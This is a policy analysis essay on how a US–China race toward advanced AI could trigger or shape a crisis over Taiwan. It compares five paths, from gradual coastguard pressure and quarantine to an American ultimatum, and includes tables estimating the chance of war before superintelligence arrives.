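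Aircraft counts are a poor guide to whether Beijing is preparing for war. CSIS's *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* interprets a small dip in late 2025 as a temporary tactical adjustment. The growing use of coastguard ships is more informative, because these ships can stop merchant vessels in the name of law enforcement.

Taiwan held local elections on 28 November 2026. President Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing distrusts, won 10 of the 22 top posts, up from five in 2022. The Kuomintang (KMT), which favours closer ties with China, fell from 14 to 11 but kept Taipei and New Taipei. In *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, Ha (2026) thinks the result makes a DPP victory in the 2028 national elections more likely. That is plausible, but voters cared mostly about issues such as housing, and the DPP won one county by only 173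 votes, according to the provisional count in Libnanews' *Taiwan*.

China's Taiwan Affairs Office responded that "reunification" could not be stopped, according to Hindustan Times' *Taiwan's ruling party secures decade-best result in local polls, opposition retains Taipei* (2026). But if Beijing came to expect the DPP to keep winning the presidency, it would have less hope of unification by agreement, whatever happened in AI.

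Analysts most often link a war with 2027, the centenary of the PLA and Xi's deadline for certain military capabilities. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, describes the Pentagon's finding that China is still progressing towards this goal despite purges and corruption investigations. The deadline doesn't commit Xi to an attack that year, and an attack could also come later. Freymann (2026), in *Defending Taiwan*, points out that Xi has not pledged to achieve unification on a fixed timeline, and American intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that Beijing sees an amphibious assault as very risky.

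### An early attack to forestall an American lead

If Chinese leaders concluded that within two years American AI would make Taiwan impossible to take, they might demand that Taipei accept unification now and that Washington stay out. They might threaten an invasion or a blockade if either refused.

Both governments would probably take the threat seriously, because they would see China's forces assembling. Freymann argues that China could not prepare fully for an invasion in secret, so a crisis would build over weeks. But if Beijing said nothing about AI, American officials might wrongly blame Taiwanese politics and press President Lai to say something conciliatory, which would not ease China's fear of American AI.

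To calm that fear, the United States would have to limit what it could later do with its lead, but a promise to do so would mean little once it was much stronger. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller mentions joint development of advanced AI with U.S. allies as a firmer reassurance. Beijing might find this less threatening if it expected the allies to restrain Washington.

Freymann recommends a protocol for signalling AI capabilities so that China does not miscalculate. This would help if Beijing overestimated the American lead, but if Beijing underestimated it, accurate signals could cause the alarm that the protocol was meant to prevent.

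An early attack on Taiwan makes sense for China only if it expects an American AI lead large enough to defeat a later invasion but too small to expel a Chinese army already on the island and backed by nuclear weapons. If China expected a smaller lead, it would have no need to hurry. Holding Taiwan would not protect China against a decisive strategic advantage, because the United States could then force it to give the island back.

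Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that any such lead will appear. They expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. They also think that uncertainty about how long a lead would last would discourage dramatic action. That uncertainty gives China a reason to wait and try to catch up, provided it thinks it will still have time to act if it can't.

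### Restricting Taiwan's trade to slow American AI

Beijing could put pressure on the chip supply and defer the question of Taiwan's status. It might demand that Washington loosen its export controls or halt a particular AI project, and threaten to restrict the supply of materials to Taiwan's chip factories if Washington refused.

China already has some of the means to do this. Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication* summarises a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Chinese customs procedures are delaying germanium, quartz and magnets bound for Taiwanese companies. Some of the companies have lost orders while waiting. China controls about 63 per cent of the world's supply of germanium, which is used in the optical links that connect machines in AI data centres. Chinese exporters must tell the authorities who the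 customer is and how the material will be used, so officials can hold up one company's shipment and let another's through.

Tom's Hardware infers that Beijing is singling out certain Taiwanese industries. The evidence for this is weak, because all of Nikkei's sources are in Taiwan and companies elsewhere may face similar delays. The delays also don't show that Beijing wants to slow American AI, since it could be punishing Taiwan or its licensing office could be slow.

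Washington would readily believe the threat, because Beijing loses little by delaying a shipment. But the ambiguity that lets Beijing deny hostile intent also makes its demand less clear, and an American official who thinks paperwork caused the delay has no reason to offer a concession.

Beijing would also have to choose between bargaining and doing lasting damage. To win a concession, it would have to promise to resume shipments, which would let American companies make up much of the shortfall. If it wanted to slow American AI for years, it would have to keep the restrictions in place whatever Washington offered, so Washington would gain nothing by conceding.

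Mild Chinese restrictions on Taiwan's chip exports would achieve little. Suppose the American stock of AI computing power normally grows 2.25-fold in a year. A 10 per cent cut in new chips would leave the stock 5.6 per cent smaller at the end of the year, which is less than a month's growth. A 50 per cent cut would set it back almost five months, but Beijing would probably need something close to a blockade to achieve that. It would then risk war for a delay that mattered only if the two countries were in a very close race.

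### An American ultimatum

The United States could use a lead in AI to demand that China stop a particular kind of pressure, such as coastguard patrols east of Taiwan. It could also demand that China give up its claim to the island.

The demand about patrols is clear, and the United States could check by satellite whether China had complied. Beijing might well believe a threat to use AI to disable the ships' communications, because carrying it out need not kill anyone. China could back down without much humiliation, for instance by saying the ships had finished their work.

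Xi would find it far harder to give up the claim, because he might expect to lose power if he did. Renouncing it also would not bind China for long, because a later leader could revive the claim once China had caught up in AI. The United States would therefore have to stay ahead indefinitely to enforce the agreement.

Beijing also has reasons to doubt American resolve. Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* questions whether the United States could afford the larger forces it might need, given a military budget that is already about $1 trillion. If the United States did spend more, China could do the same. Better AI might weaken this argument by making American forces stronger at the same cost, but it would not make Americans care more about Taiwan.

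In return for backing down, Beijing would want assurance that Taiwan would not then declare independence. Freymann would keep the One China policy, under which Washington recognises Beijing as China's only legal government. He would add "structured ambiguity", his term for a warning that the United States will answer any coercive change to the status quo with a proportionate step. This approach fits a demand about patrols because it gives China a reason not to go further and does not require it to abandon its claim to Taiwan.

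China's nuclear weapons are an obstacle to forcing it to renounce its claim to Taiwan, because China would probably accept a higher risk of nuclear war to defend what it regards as its own territory than another country would to make China give up that claim. The obstacle would remain unless the other country could disarm China.

### Gradual pressure, with help from Chinese AI

Freymann thinks the most likely and most dangerous crisis is in the "grey zone", where a state uses coercion short of armed attack. He told The Wire China, in *Eyck Freymann on Defending Taiwan* (2026), that Xi has a coherent strategy for taking Taiwan by combining every kind of national power, and that the United States has no equivalent strategy to deter him.

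China's pressure on Taiwan starts with steps that seem too small to fight over. The Chinese coastguard has reportedly radioed merchant ships near Taiwan to ask about their routes and cargoes and to assert authority over the waters. In June 2026 China began what it called a special law-enforcement operation east of the island and then kept up its patrols, according to The Tribune's *China’s grey zone pressure on Taiwan could trigger crisis, Stanford scholar warns*. Freymann, the Stanford scholar, fears this could lead to "legal encirclement". If enough ships comply, Beijing can establish the principle that trade with Taiwan needs its approval.

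The next step would be a quarantine. *The Real Threat to Taiwan* (Freymann, 2026) describes a scenario in which shippers, airlines and insurers obey Chinese customs inspectors, and Beijing gains control of most of Taiwan's links to the outside world. After making only modest demands of the companies, Beijing would eventually demand that Taipei accept an arrangement like Hong Kong's.

Many companies would probably comply, because defiance could be expensive. If a ship and its cargo are worth $100 million, a 1 per cent chance of losing both adds $1 million to the fair cost of insuring one voyage. Hanacek and Richards, in *Asymmetric Spending*, draw a similar lesson from the Strait of Hormuz, where selective strikes, harassment and volatile insurance costs recently disrupted traffic without mass sinkings or a total closure.

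A quarantine might at first do little visible harm. Trade could continue under Chinese rules, so the United States would have to set off the economic crisis itself if it wanted to resist. Freymann describes Washington's choice as either letting Taiwan slip away with its chip factories intact or accepting a massive economic shock and a risk of general war. In the first case, Beijing might gain a say over who receives the world's best AI chips, even if it had started the pressure for other reasons.

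AI could make this campaign cheaper. China could use it to search shipping records for the owners most likely to give in, look for weaknesses in the networks of ports and power companies, and tailor propaganda to particular groups of voters. China would not need better AI than the United States has to do any of this.

Taiwan's November elections provide some early evidence about propaganda. Before the vote, Taiwanese officials warned of thousands of suspected cases of misinformation or interference. Hindustan Times also mentions reports of hundreds of China-linked AI-generated videos that spread false claims about politicians Beijing dislikes. The DPP still had its best local results in a decade, but Puma Shen, a campaigner against disinformation whom Beijing has sanctioned, lost Taipei's mayoral race by eight percentage points. Nobody knows whether the videos affected either result.

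Beijing could promise normal trade to anyone who complied, and that might satisfy a shipping company. Taipei would have less reason to trust the promise, because every ship that accepted a Chinese inspection would make it easier for Beijing to insist on inspecting the next. Many Taiwanese also distrust offers of autonomy after the security law Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in 2020.

Chinese military writings give some reason to doubt that Beijing plans to proceed so gradually. Hanacek and Richards cite PLA sources that describe a "Joint Blockade Campaign", a wartime operation that may open with large missile strikes on ports, followed by mines and a fight for control of the sea and air. But they argue that forces built for such a campaign also give China more ways to apply pressure short of war. Sean Su, a Taiwan-based commentator, told Military Times that the PLA has never shown it can keep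 up a blockade for weeks. Coastguard inspections would be much easier to sustain.

Freymann's proposed deterrent is "avalanche decoupling", in which the United States and its allies would phase out trade with China on a predictable schedule, starting with the most critical goods. Responsible Statecraft sees a weakness in this plan, because Freymann himself says China is well placed to withstand economic pressure. Freymann believes China could survive losing the American market but not the allies' markets as well, because its export factories employ nearly 100 million people. The threat's credibility would therefore depend on how willing the allies were to carry it out.

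### Taiwan in a bargain over AI

A deal that affects Taiwan would suit Trump, who already treats the island as something to bargain with. Beijing might ask him to stop arms sales, state his opposition to Taiwanese independence or let China buy better chips. In return, Washington might ask for limits on Chinese AI. Each side could credibly threaten to carry on with what it was already doing.

The main obstacle to arms control for AI is verification. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it combines two features. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so inspectors would need detailed access to tell them apart. AI is also so widespread in the economy and the armed forces that this access would reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Nuclear inspections are easier to accept because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's conventional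 forces. To check an AI model, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, training data and the plans for using it.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make other weapons harder to identify too. A navy could put missile launchers on a crewless cargo ship that looks just like a commercial one. This would be a particular problem in the Taiwan Strait, where China already uses civilian ferries to rehearse landings.

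One proposal would create a cartel of leading states and companies to make military AI easier to recognise, rather than limit AI itself. Members might have to put digital watermarks in military systems, or run them on special hardware and separate networks. They would deny advanced military AI to countries that broke the rules, much as nuclear suppliers require safeguards from their customers. But a government could cheat by leaving out the watermark, and auditors looking for unmarked systems would still need access to secrets.

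Vaynman and Volpe also argue that AI lacks the choke points that would let a single power control it. Taiwan's chip industry is a strong counterexample, since one company makes nearly all of the most powerful AI processors. Inspectors can count processors more easily than they can examine algorithms, so an agreement on chips might be easier to verify than one on AI, although smuggling would still be a problem.

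Trading Taiwan's security for limits on Chinese AI would be a poor exchange for the United States. Beijing could see whether American arms deliveries had stopped, but Washington could not easily tell whether a Chinese laboratory had slowed down. China could also resume AI training within weeks, while Taiwan might never regain the autonomy it had lost. A series of small exchanges would be safer. For example, Washington could release a batch of chips for each month that China suspended its patrols, and stop if the patrols resumed.

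Washington could not hand Taiwan over to Beijing even if it wanted to. It could stop helping the island, but Congress might object, and Taiwan's government could refuse to negotiate. Vaynman and Volpe also consider a deal between two countries too narrow, because companies and other states have significant AI capabilities.

### What Taiwan could do

Taipei could respond to a quarantine by escorting ships and telling their captains to ignore Chinese instructions. Beijing would then have to choose between using force and letting the ships through, though a collision could give it an excuse to escalate. Freymann thinks Taiwan's willingness to resist, its allies' unity and the reaction of financial markets might become clear within hours and shape the rest of the crisis.

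Stockpiles would give Taiwan more time. CSIS's blockade games suggest that fuel for power stations would be one of the most useful things to store. Freymann also recommends government-backed shipping insurance, which would reduce the financial pressure on shipowners to comply with China.

Nuclear power could also help, because reactors need new fuel much less often than coal or gas plants. Taiwanese voters appear to have approved a return to nuclear power in a referendum held on the same day as the local elections. But the question did not specify a power station or a starting date, so the vote alone will not restart a reactor.

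Taiwan could also make political concessions. The KMT's chairwoman, Cheng Li-wun, met Xi in April 2026, according to HeadTopics' *DPP makes best local election gains since 2014*. A KMT president might be able to restart the government-to-government talks that collapsed in 2016. Talks could make Beijing more patient and give Taiwan time to prepare. They would be more dangerous if Taiwan accepted Chinese authority over its trade, because Beijing could then use that authority to demand more.

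Taipei has some control over Taiwan's chip factories through export licences and its influence over how quickly TSMC moves production abroad. But a threat to withhold chips from the United States would be hard to believe, because Taiwan depends on American help. Taipei could not freely offer China more advanced chips either, because American export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Its most useful policy may be to make the factories hard for an invader to run while remaining a reliable supplier in peacetime.

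A much more drastic option would be to revive the nuclear weapons programme that Taiwan ended under American pressure in the 1980s. This would take time and be hard to hide, and Beijing would probably attack if it found out.

### Which might come first

AI forecasts that leave out a war over Taiwan become less reliable the longer superintelligence takes to arrive. The table shows the chance that such a war begins before superintelligence arrives, for several assumed levels of annual risk.

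| Annual chance of war | Superintelligence in 2 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 3% | 6% | 14% | 26% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |

Around the start of 2026, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at about 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. That is about 11 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. The figures appear to exclude a blockade, and other markets gave higher odds for a more limited conflict.

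These odds seem too high for an invasion. Play-money traders lose little by being wrong, and the estimates fit poorly with American intelligence on how Beijing sees the risks. In *Zero-Sum*, a review of three books about Taiwan, Nathan (2026) treats an invasion or blockade as a constant risk but not necessarily an imminent one. An annual chance of 1 to 3 per cent seems more reasonable for an invasion, with a higher chance of a quarantine, though there is no good way to measure either.

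The table also assumes that AI progress does not affect the chance of war. If a visible American lead frightened Beijing, the risk would rise as superintelligence approached. A short intelligence explosion might leave Beijing time to order customs inspections but not to invade.

A war that came first would interrupt the supply of chips, and governments might also take control of laboratories or attack data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Next Taiwan Crisis Won't Be Like the Last* (2025) predicts that a war would draw in other powers and spread geographically. If the United States lost much of its lead in AI, it would have less time to spend on safety. In peace negotiations, China might demand looser export controls, and a president who did not expect AGI soon might see little harm in agreeing.

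### How much each path depends on superintelligence

The table ranks the paths from most to least dependent on superintelligence.

| Path | What it requires of AI | What could start it without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| American ultimatum | To end China's claim, a lead that overcomes its nuclear deterrent | A narrower demand about patrols, backed by better cyber weapons |
| Early Chinese attack | Beijing expects a large American lead | A mistaken forecast, or a belief that peaceful unification has become impossible |
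| Trade restrictions | Beijing thinks a delay of months is worth the cost | A dispute over export controls |
| US–China bargain | Both governments value AI enough to trade for it | A summit, a chip sale or an arms package |
| Gradual pressure | Nothing beyond current systems | More coastguard inspections, or a Taiwanese election |

The early attack ranks below the ultimatum because Beijing needs only to expect an American lead, even mistakenly. It ranks above trade restrictions because Beijing would have to be far more certain to start a war than to delay a shipment. The bargain's rank depends on its terms. The two governments already negotiate over chips, but they would probably have to fear advanced AI much more before either accepted strict limits on its own laboratories.

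Gradual pressure is the most likely of the five to cause a crisis in the next year or two, because it has already begun. AI might make it more effective, but Beijing could impose a quarantine with the ships and customs officials it has now.
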